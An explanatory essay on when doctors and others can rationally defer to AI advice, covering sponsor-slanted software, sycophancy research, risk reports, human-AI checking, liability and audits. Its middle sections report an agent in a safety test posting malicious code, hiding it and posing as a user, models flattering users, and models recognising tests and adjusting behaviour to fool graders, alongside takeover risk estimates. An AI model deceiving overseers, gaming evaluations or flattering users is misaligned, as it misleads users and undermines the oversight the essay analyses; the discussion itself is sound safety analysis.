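Deciding alone is better than delegating only when *b* exceeds about 0.29, where *b*² reaches 1/12. So a doctor can rationally defer to an adviser who is known to want something else, provided the difference is small. The doctor could also let the adviser propose a dose but keep a veto, much as someone checking an AI's output does. Dessein shows that this typically leaves the decision-maker worse off than full delegation would, unless the conflict is extreme. An adviser who expects vetoes will propose doses the doctor will accept, so the doctor learns less about the patient from the proposals.

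Two features of the model limit how well it applies to AI. First, the doctor in the model knows nothing about the individual patient, so the doctor's own estimates are typically off by 0.29. A doctor whose estimates are typically off by 0.1 should take the decision back once *b* exceeds 0.1. Second, the adviser in the model changes its advice when the doctor discounts it. A program that always recommends 0.05 too much does not react, so a doctor who knows about the excess can subtract it and lose nothing. A known slant in fixed software is therefore even less of a problem than in the model, at least until the vendor updates the software.

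Later work found cases in which delegating is worse than taking advice. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the adviser choose what to learn. An adviser who will make the decision learns only what serves the adviser's own goal, but one who has to persuade a sceptical decision-maker may learn things that are useful to both. The decision-maker then does better by listening than by delegating. This matters for AI because a developer decides what a system learns. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias. For some levels of disagreement, this arrangement is also better than delegation.

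### When the score misses the divergence

An AI's goals need separate attention only when their effects don't show up in its accuracy score. If a hospital could score every dose against what was best for the patient, a system that recommended 0.05 too much would be slightly inaccurate, whatever its goals, and the hospital could compare the system's errors with the doctors'.

This can happen because nobody knows how large *b* is, or because it varies from case to case. The average loss from delegation is then the average of *b*², which equals

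(average of *b*)² + variance of *b*.

A system that raises some doses and lowers others may have an average divergence of zero. If the standard deviation is 0.3, delegating to it still results in an average loss of 0.09, which is worse than deciding alone.

Limiting what the adviser can do makes an unknown divergence much less dangerous. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that *b* is 0.05 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1. Delegation without limits has an expected loss of 0.102, so the doctor should decide alone. But if the pharmacy refuses any dose above 1, an adviser with a *b* of 1 can at most prescribe 1 for everyone, and the expected loss falls to 0.036.

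Accuracy scores also cover only questions whose answers someone can check. For example, a medical AI might answer questions about diagnosis, which a laboratory later checks, and about which of two drugs to prescribe, where nobody finds out how the other drug would have worked. If it gets 95 percent of the diagnoses right but always recommends its sponsor's drug, which is the better choice for half of the patients, its published accuracy of 95 percent will be correct for the diagnoses. But a doctor who relies on that score when choosing a drug will choose the worse one for half of the patients.

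Doctors who used Practice Fusion's patient-records software, which also displayed alerts with treatment advice, were in a similar position. In 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. It admitted soliciting nearly $1 million from a major opioid company to create an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion had promoted the deal by promising a good return on the investment.

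The government also alleged that Practice Fusion made 13 other such arrangements with drug companies. It said the company let sponsors choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when a doctor would see it and, in some cases, draft its wording. The company did not admit these civil claims, and no court ruled on them.

This software was much simpler than current AI, but the case shows that a record of accuracy can reveal little about goals. A doctor could see every day that the program stored test results correctly, but that was no evidence about the pain alert. Even an alert in which every sentence is true can mislead if a marketing department has chosen which patients trigger it. The Justice Department gives no estimate of how many prescriptions the alert changed, so the case is better evidence of a motive and a method than of how much harm the alert did.

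Calling these doctors biased for trusting the alerts would be unfair, because the company hid the reason for distrust. The charge would be fairer against a doctor who learned of the payment and kept following the pain alert as before.

### Assistants that agree with the user

An AI's goals can diverge from the user's even when no one is paying for them to. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that human raters, and models trained on their ratings, often preferred answers that agreed with a user's mistake to answers that corrected it. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree with users sycophancy.

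Measurements of sycophancy vary with the definition. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which models showed sycophancy in 58.2 percent of cases involving medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7 percent of cases, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one after the user disagreed. The second figure is the better measure of harm, since a model that gives up a wrong answer when a user objects has helped that user. Personal questions often have no right answer, so researchers compare models with people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than humans do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical.

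Sycophancy matters for deference because it makes the AI's answer depend on the user's. In the rash example, the doctor and the system disagree on 20 patients in 100, and the system is right about 15 of them. Suppose the doctor types in a hunch before asking, and the system adopts it in a random half of those disagreements. The system's accuracy falls from 90 percent to 85. Its agreement also becomes weaker evidence, because the doctor is now right about 86 percent of the patients on whom they agree, down from 94 percent when the system answered independently. A test that gave the system only photographs would miss both effects. The doctor can avoid the problem by asking without revealing the hunch.

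*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice when an assistant is being sycophantic. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic answers worsened people's social judgment, yet people trusted and preferred the models that gave them. A hospital that compared AI systems by asking doctors how satisfied they were could therefore choose the more sycophantic one. However, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that more agreement does not always increase trust, and that its effects depend on the task and on how the assistant expresses it.

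Advertising gives companies a reason to steer users. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve language models by repeating earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations. Adding a user instruction of about thirty tokens (short pieces of text) removed the effect of sponsorship in every model, except when the sponsored products were themselves harmful. So users can sometimes undo a commercial slant easily, but only if they suspect one.

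A slant in an assistant's questions is harder to suspect. Say a shopper cares a little about a laptop's battery and a great deal about its weight, and the sponsored laptop has the best battery but is heavy. An assistant that asks only about the battery will get a truthful answer, follow it and recommend the wrong laptop. An accuracy test that compared the recommendation with the shopper's stated needs would find no error. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this in a simulation. A mild instruction to favour the sponsor had no effect, but an explicit instruction to steer shoppers through the choice of questions did have one.

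The simulation shows that this kind of steering is possible, but not how often real shoppers encounter it. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research on AI product recommendations has used researchers' own queries, sent directly to the models, rather than the apps that consumers use.

### Training for high scores

The worry about more advanced AI is that it may learn to satisfy whoever grades it. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, gave a series of lectures in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the lectures' argument that training rewards a system for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. In terms of the dosing example, nobody chose *b* or knows how large it is.

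According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better grading would help with the next few generations of models, but no current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

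In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, evhub (2025) judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. That worry is one expert's forecast about systems more powerful than those that now advise doctors, and it doesn't tell us how far current systems' goals diverge from their users'. A doctor could accept both opinions and still defer to a current system about a rash.

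Current systems provide some evidence, though. Field recounts Christiano's description of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site to complete a challenge. It then hid what it had done and created a second identity, posing as a user, to persuade the code's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses an incident of unauthorized actions in the institute's testing, along with three of the company's own. Anthropic attributes them to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In all of these tests, the evaluators had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But a grader who checked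 only whether the agent completed its challenge would have counted the behaviour as a success.

Better grading would not be enough if AI systems behaved differently while being graded. Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can become aware of being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

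How much this damages a test depends on how reliably a system recognises one. Suppose one system in ten steers its users towards a sponsor, but never during a test. Every system then passes every test, so after a thousand passes the chance that a particular system steers users is still one in ten. Now suppose the steering system fails to recognise each test with a 5 percent chance, independently, and is caught whenever it does. It would have a 0.6 percent chance of passing 100 tests, and a system that passed them all would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being one that steers users. Evaluators therefore learn much more from a modest number of tests that look like ordinary work than from a large number that are easy to recognise.

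### What evidence about goals could justify deference

A user needs no evidence about an AI's goals when the answer can be checked completely, as when a computer verifies a mathematical proof. For other answers, the evidence has to show only that the AI's goals are close enough to the user's. The doctor whose own estimates are typically off by 0.1 needs good reason to believe that the divergence is smaller than that.

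The easiest evidence to get is who pays for the advice and who wrote the instructions behind it. That information would have exposed Practice Fusion's pain alert without any study of prescriptions. Practice Fusion's settlement requires an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before the company uses it, and the company must publish documents about its conduct. But knowing about a payment doesn't show how much it changed the advice, and a model trained on ratings may be slanted even if nobody paid for it to be.

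A hospital can measure a suspected slant toward a sponsor with cases where the patient's interests and the sponsor's call for different answers. It could submit the same patient's record twice, changing only which company is named as the sponsor. Any consistent difference in the recommendations would come from the sponsorship, so the hospital would not need to know which drug was better. It could test for sycophancy in the same way by changing only the opinion the doctor expresses. These tests detect only divergences that someone has thought of, and they work only if the system treats test records the same as real ones. Repeating the comparison on a sample of real patients would help with the second problem.

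Divergences that nobody has thought of are much harder to rule out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment (goals at odds with the intended ones) that the company has not discovered. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the processes that produced the current models, and direct assessments of their behaviour. Each of these alone supports a conclusion between "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely", and together they could justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all fail for the same reason. The report lists as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they did, both the current assessments and the company's good experience with earlier models would be less reassuring.

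Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low" in its August 2026 report, up from "very low" in the previous edition (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In an October assessment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

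Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted their review. It did neither, and METR did not change any of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Even so, reviewers who see only what a company has written will have trouble finding what the company has missed. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its employees', and said that evaluators need to be independent as well as expert. That team's conclusions would deserve more weight than a review of a document.

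METR agreed that the risk was low because of limited capability. Like the pharmacy's refusal to give doses above 1, limited capability restricts the harm a system could do if its goals turned out to be wrong, but it doesn't establish what those goals are. It is a good reason to defer for now, but it weakens as models become more capable, even though their accuracy records usually improve and strengthen the ordinary case for deferring to them. Anyone who keeps deferring as models improve therefore needs new evidence about the models' goals, or firm limits on their actions that don't depend on the models being weak.

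## What changes when AI is more accurate than its checkers

A doctor who has good evidence that an AI's goals are sound still has to decide whether to keep checking its answers. Checking corrects some of the AI's errors but also overturns some of its right answers. As the AI becomes more accurate, checkers have fewer errors to correct and more right answers they could overturn by mistake.

### When checking does more harm than good

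In the earlier example, a check corrects half of an AI's errors and wrongly overturns 1 percent of its right answers. The table applies the checking rule to 10,000 answers at three error rates.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Effect on total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 90 | 410 fewer |
| 2% | 100 | 98 | 2 fewer |
| 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 95 more |

If *L* is the harm from one wrong answer, the average check prevents about 0.041*L* of harm at a 10 percent error rate and almost none at 2 percent. At 0.1 percent it adds about 0.01*L*. None of this counts the checker's time. If a check corrects a share *s* of the errors and overturns a share *f* of the right answers, it reduces mistakes only when the AI's error rate is above

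*f* / (*s* + *f*),

which is just under 2 percent in this example.

The errors of a better AI may also be harder to spot, since developers probably fix the obvious ones first. If checkers corrected only 20 percent of errors, the break-even rate would rise to nearly 5 percent. But checkers can lower that rate by overriding the AI only on very strong evidence. A doctor who rejects the AI's answer only when the photograph doesn't show the rash will spoil almost no right answers, so this quick check stays worthwhile even with a very accurate AI. The table treats all mistakes as equally harmful, so a check for tenfold overdoses may be worthwhile even below the break-even rate.

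### How much the checker contributes

Douer and Meyer's measure of a person's contribution, which they call ResQu (for "responsibility quantification"), shows how little a good checker may have left to do. It is

contribution = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*),

where *X* is the person's decision, *Y* is the AI's answer, *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the entropy of *X* that remains once we know *Y*. For a yes-or-no decision with a probability *p* of "yes",

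*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 1 when either decision is equally likely and 0 when the decision is certain.

Suppose a weld inspector and an AI each say "crack" for half of all welds, and the inspector agrees with the AI 95 percent of the time, whichever answer it gives. The inspector's decision has an entropy of 1 bit before we know the AI's answer and 0.29 bits afterwards, so the inspector contributes 29 percent of the decision. At 99 percent agreement, the figure is 8 percent. The measure captures influence rather than usefulness, since an inspector who reversed a random 5 percent of the AI's answers would also score 29 percent while making the results worse.

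*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proves that a person who uses an AI as well as possible contributes less as the AI gets better at the task. In the paper's main example, which concerns weapons that identify targets, that contribution falls below 20 percent once the AI's *d*′ is more than double the person's.

Real people contribute a larger share than they should. In one of Douer and Meyer's experiments, 60 students played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Half of them did a hard version, in which their own *d*′ was 1. With a system whose *d*′ was 2.3, these students should have contributed 12 percent but contributed 46 percent. Their *d*′ with the system was 2.0, so they would have done better by relying on the system alone. Douer and Meyer attribute this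 mainly to the students overestimating their own ability.

A low contribution is only right if the AI is set up for the person's priorities. For a second experiment, Douer and Meyer designed a system that was just as good at telling sound items from defective ones, but its cut-off was set so far towards avoiding missed defects that it flagged 65 percent of the sound items. According to the model, the same students should contribute 73 percent when working with that system. A person can therefore need to contribute a lot even when working with a much more capable AI, if its maker has set the cut-off for somebody else's purposes.

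### People with AI against AI alone

If people tend to give their own judgment too much weight, pairing a person with a more accurate AI should usually produce worse results than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by pooling more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI than today's language models. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better.

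Newer AI has not changed the pattern. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

That shortfall is based on only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone, and the results varied widely. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the teams. When a person and an AI are about equally good, luck helps decide which scores higher, and the team is then compared with the lucky one. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the radiology finding that hospitals may do best to give each case to either a person or the AI. But Vaccaro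 and colleagues caution that these experiments may have differed in other ways.

Medical trials have found similar results, with exceptions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial, published in 2026 by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. But doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

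In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a 2025 study of detecting bleeding in the brain, radiologists who could see the AI's results were right 99.5 percent of the time, while the AI alone was right 90.1 percent of the time. The AI raised 293 false alarms and the radiologists raised 4. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, also from 2025, studied children with a rare disease that makes bones brittle. When at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases. A hospital that stopped checking these two systems because it believed AI was now better than doctors would have made a serious mistake.

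In forecasting, the best AI systems have nearly caught up with the best people. The platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier and far too small a lead to rule out chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion about superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records.

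Combining two forecasters' predictions helps most when the forecasters are equally good and make different mistakes. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested whether combining human and AI predictions about how new ventures would fare improved on either alone. Combining the best human's predictions with those of the best model, Google's since superseded Gemini 2.5 Pro, was no better than using the model alone. The experiment combined only finished predictions, so people and AI might do better if they discussed a question first.

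### Reasons to keep a person that do not depend on accuracy

Even people who agree about AI's accuracy may disagree about who should decide. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an August 2026 article in the medical journal *JAMA* by the investor Vinod Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others. They argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that requiring a human to stay involved may make care worse. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association insists doctors must remain central and can't be replaced. Each side has a professional or financial interest in who decides.

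The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. But in an October 2026 commentary, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they write that "the clinician's enduring role is accountability". Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. There may be no correct answer for an AI to find, and someone has to be accountable for the choice. Parsons and Rodman add that this accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome.

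This is a good argument about treatment, where a patient's wishes matter and an accuracy score doesn't capture them. It is weaker for a diagnosis, such as whether a rash is eczema or fungus. If the AI is much better than the doctor at telling them apart, a doctor who uses it well will contribute very little to the answer. Blaming the doctor for each wrong diagnosis would then make them what some researchers call a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. Douer and Meyer warn that falsely treating people as responsible can expose them to unjustified legal liability. It would be fairer to hold doctors accountable for what they control, such as using a system without a good record or failing to arrange a follow-up visit.

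Another reason is that a doctor who always defers may lose the ability to diagnose rashes, leaving the clinic with nobody to take over if the system breaks down. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* reports a survey in which 88 percent of physicians were at least mildly apprehensive about losing skills to AI. The survey didn't measure actual loss. Even if the loss is real, doctors could prevent it without overruling the AI. They could write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, then adopt the AI's answer and learn from any difference. This takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

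Under Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, people can contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for human intervention. This right is about fair treatment, but it can also direct checkers to the cases where they are most useful. Suppose an AI gets 2 percent of 10,000 decisions wrong, and people appeal half of the wrong decisions and 2 percent of the right ones. Checkers receive 296 appeals, of which 100, or about a third, are about wrong decisions. If they correct half of these and wrongly overturn 1 percent of the right decisions they review, they reduce the number of mistakes by about 48. If they checked all 10,000 decisions equally well, they would reduce it by only two, because they would correct 100 mistakes and introduce 98.

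Appeals work only for errors that people can see. A patient whose rash doubles in size will come back, but one whom an AI has wrongly cleared of cancer has no reason to complain.

### Doctors who overrule AI in court

Accountability also gives doctors a reason to defer to AI regardless of which answer is better for the patient. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on November 23 that such doctors may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the underlying study, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI*.

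More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. When the case description did not mention AI, 56 percent sided with the patient, compared with 50 percent when an AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had detected it and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9 percent sided with the patient (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI risk*). In the other case, 78.7 percent did so when an AI had detected a lung cancer that the radiologist missed.

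Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, and the radiologist has good reason to think that only five show a bleed but can't tell which five. Missing a bleed does 10 units of harm, and an unnecessary follow-up scan does 1. Overriding all the flags does 50 units of harm (5 × 10), while following them all does 95, so the patients as a group are better off if the radiologist overrides. But if all five patients with missed bleeds sue, and courts find against the radiologist as often as these participants did, the radiologist will lose three or four of the suits. The other 95 patients are unlikely to sue over an extra scan, so following the AI is safer for the radiologist.

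This radiologist has judged the AI correctly and accepts its flags because of the risk of a lawsuit, so training about AI's limitations would not help. A researcher watching might still diagnose automation bias. If the AI were right in most disagreements, the same pressure would push radiologists towards the better answer. The size of the effect in real courts is uncertain, because jurors deliberate together and most malpractice cases settle before trial.

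In other experiments, support from an AI also made a doctor's choice look more reasonable. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people in the United States and Germany about a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. On a seven-point scale, American adults rated a nonstandard dose 5.16 for reasonableness when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. German physicians, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint, showed a similar difference. Accepting an AI's nonstandard advice seemed about as reasonable as rejecting it and giving the standard dose.

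Doctors can protect themselves from liability in ways that don't help patients. In a later experiment by Bernstein's team, nearly 75 percent of 282 participants acting as jurors found that a radiologist had breached the duty of care after reading a scan once, with the AI's warning already on it. That fell to 53 percent when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after the warning, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the extra reading didn't help the patient.

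Giving jurors the AI's error rates is a more promising remedy. When participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the share who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third in the case where the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed. Disclosing error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. The American Medical Association wants new laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws could reduce the pressure to defer, but only if they also protected doctors who reasonably overrule an AI.

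*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a clinician may be liable for accepting a wrong AI recommendation as well as for rejecting a right one. It cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The article recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, and that they give a reason beyond the fact that the AI recommended it. This is sensible for treatment decisions, but for a diagnosis, the AI's record on similar patients may be the best reason a doctor has. A rule that excluded it would encourage doctors to invent other reasons.

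### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act is less direct. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

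Apart from that special case, the article doesn't require a person to check every output, and it sets no target for how often overseers should override. An overseer who usually defers because the system has a better record could therefore comply, as long as they understood its limits and could step in. The power to stop a system may also matter more as AI improves, because a person who can't improve on the AI's individual answers may still be able to turn it off when its error rate rises.

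Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment agreed in 2026 postponed it from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### From checking cases to auditing policies

A pilot in Utah shows how oversight can move from individual decisions to the policy as a whole. Since October 5, 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

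Approval in advance can stop a bad prescription but can also block a good one. Review after the patient has the prescription finds mistakes, sometimes in time to change it. A weekly sample misses most individual mistakes, but it can show how often the AI makes them and so whether the pilot should continue.

The early stages provide only modest evidence. By the rule of three, seeing no serious errors in 100 patients rules out serious error rates above about 3 percent, and seeing none in 500 rules out rates above about 0.6 percent. That evidence would be far too weak for a powerful heart drug, but it is more reasonable here because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

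Sampling also lets reviewers be more thorough. A physician who spends 30 seconds on each of 10,000 prescriptions works for about 83 hours. In the same time, the physician could spend 25 minutes on each of 200 prescriptions, long enough to call the patient and ask what happened. The careful checks give a much better estimate of the error rate, though the quick ones might catch more individual errors.

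An audit also needs to compare the AI's results with what would have happened without it. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, published in 2026, evaluated a breast screening policy in which an AI clears the mammograms it classifies as safe and radiologists read only the rest. The AI cleared 223 women who had cancer. A reviewer checking each case would count 223 failures, but radiologists had also missed 82 of these cancers in ordinary practice, so the policy added 141 missed cancers.

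The mammograms that the AI kept for radiologists also included 66 cancers they had missed. With fewer mammograms to read, radiologists might find some of these. If they found 10 percent, the policy would add 134 missed cancers, and if they found 70 percent, it would add 95. Radiologists would have about 85,000 fewer readings to do, or roughly 600 to 900 fewer for each additional cancer missed. Many people would reject that trade-off, and the health service could choose a stricter cut-off, but nobody could make this policy decision by looking at one mammogram.

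Audits should cover the checkers too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that official guidance rarely specifies how to tell whether human oversight is working. A hospital could start, as Meehl proposed, by counting how many of its doctors' overrides were right.

### Finding the truth without experts

All these audits need a way to tell which answers were right. Researchers often use a panel of experts, as in the radiology experiment, but this doesn't work well when the AI is more accurate than the panel. Suppose a panel is right on 95 percent of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 98 percent, with independent errors. Scored against the panel's answers, the AI would appear to be right about 93 percent of the time, and even a perfect AI would score only 95 percent. A doctor who makes most of the same mistakes as the panel could score higher than either AI, and would seem qualified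 to overrule them.

In mathematics, people don't have to check an AI's work themselves, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable language. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines long, written in a language called Lean, and reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

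Someone who accepts this proof has to trust the program that checks its steps, but doesn't have to trust Claude's judgment or know how often Claude is right. People still need to confirm that the statement the program verified is the Riemann hypothesis. That is much less work than following the proof, and experts can do it even if they could never have found the proof.

Few medical answers can be checked completely, but a simple rule can sometimes check part of one. *Grading the Graders* (2026) tested a language model on invented patients and used a fixed rule to flag confident diagnoses made without the necessary laboratory results. The rule caught all three such mistakes, including one that a human reviewer had marked as correct. Three is a very small sample, and the rule could show only that evidence was missing, not which disease the patient had.

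Later events can settle other questions. Metaculus doesn't need experts to judge its forecasters, because it can wait to see what happens. Medicine is harder, since a doctor who gives one drug never learns how the patient would have done on another. A hospital can get around this by letting the AI decide for a random half of its patients and doctors for the other half, then comparing how the two groups fare. Nobody has to know the right decision for any individual. Such a trial would be ethical only if there were real doubt about whether the AI or the doctors made better decisions, and it might need thousands of patients to detect a small difference.

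In the rash example, the correct diagnosis becomes clear within weeks, because either condition gets worse under the wrong cream. If the clinic called every patient after two weeks and recorded whether the rash had got worse, it could find out how often the system was right when the doctor disagreed, even if no dermatologist could tell the two conditions apart by eye.
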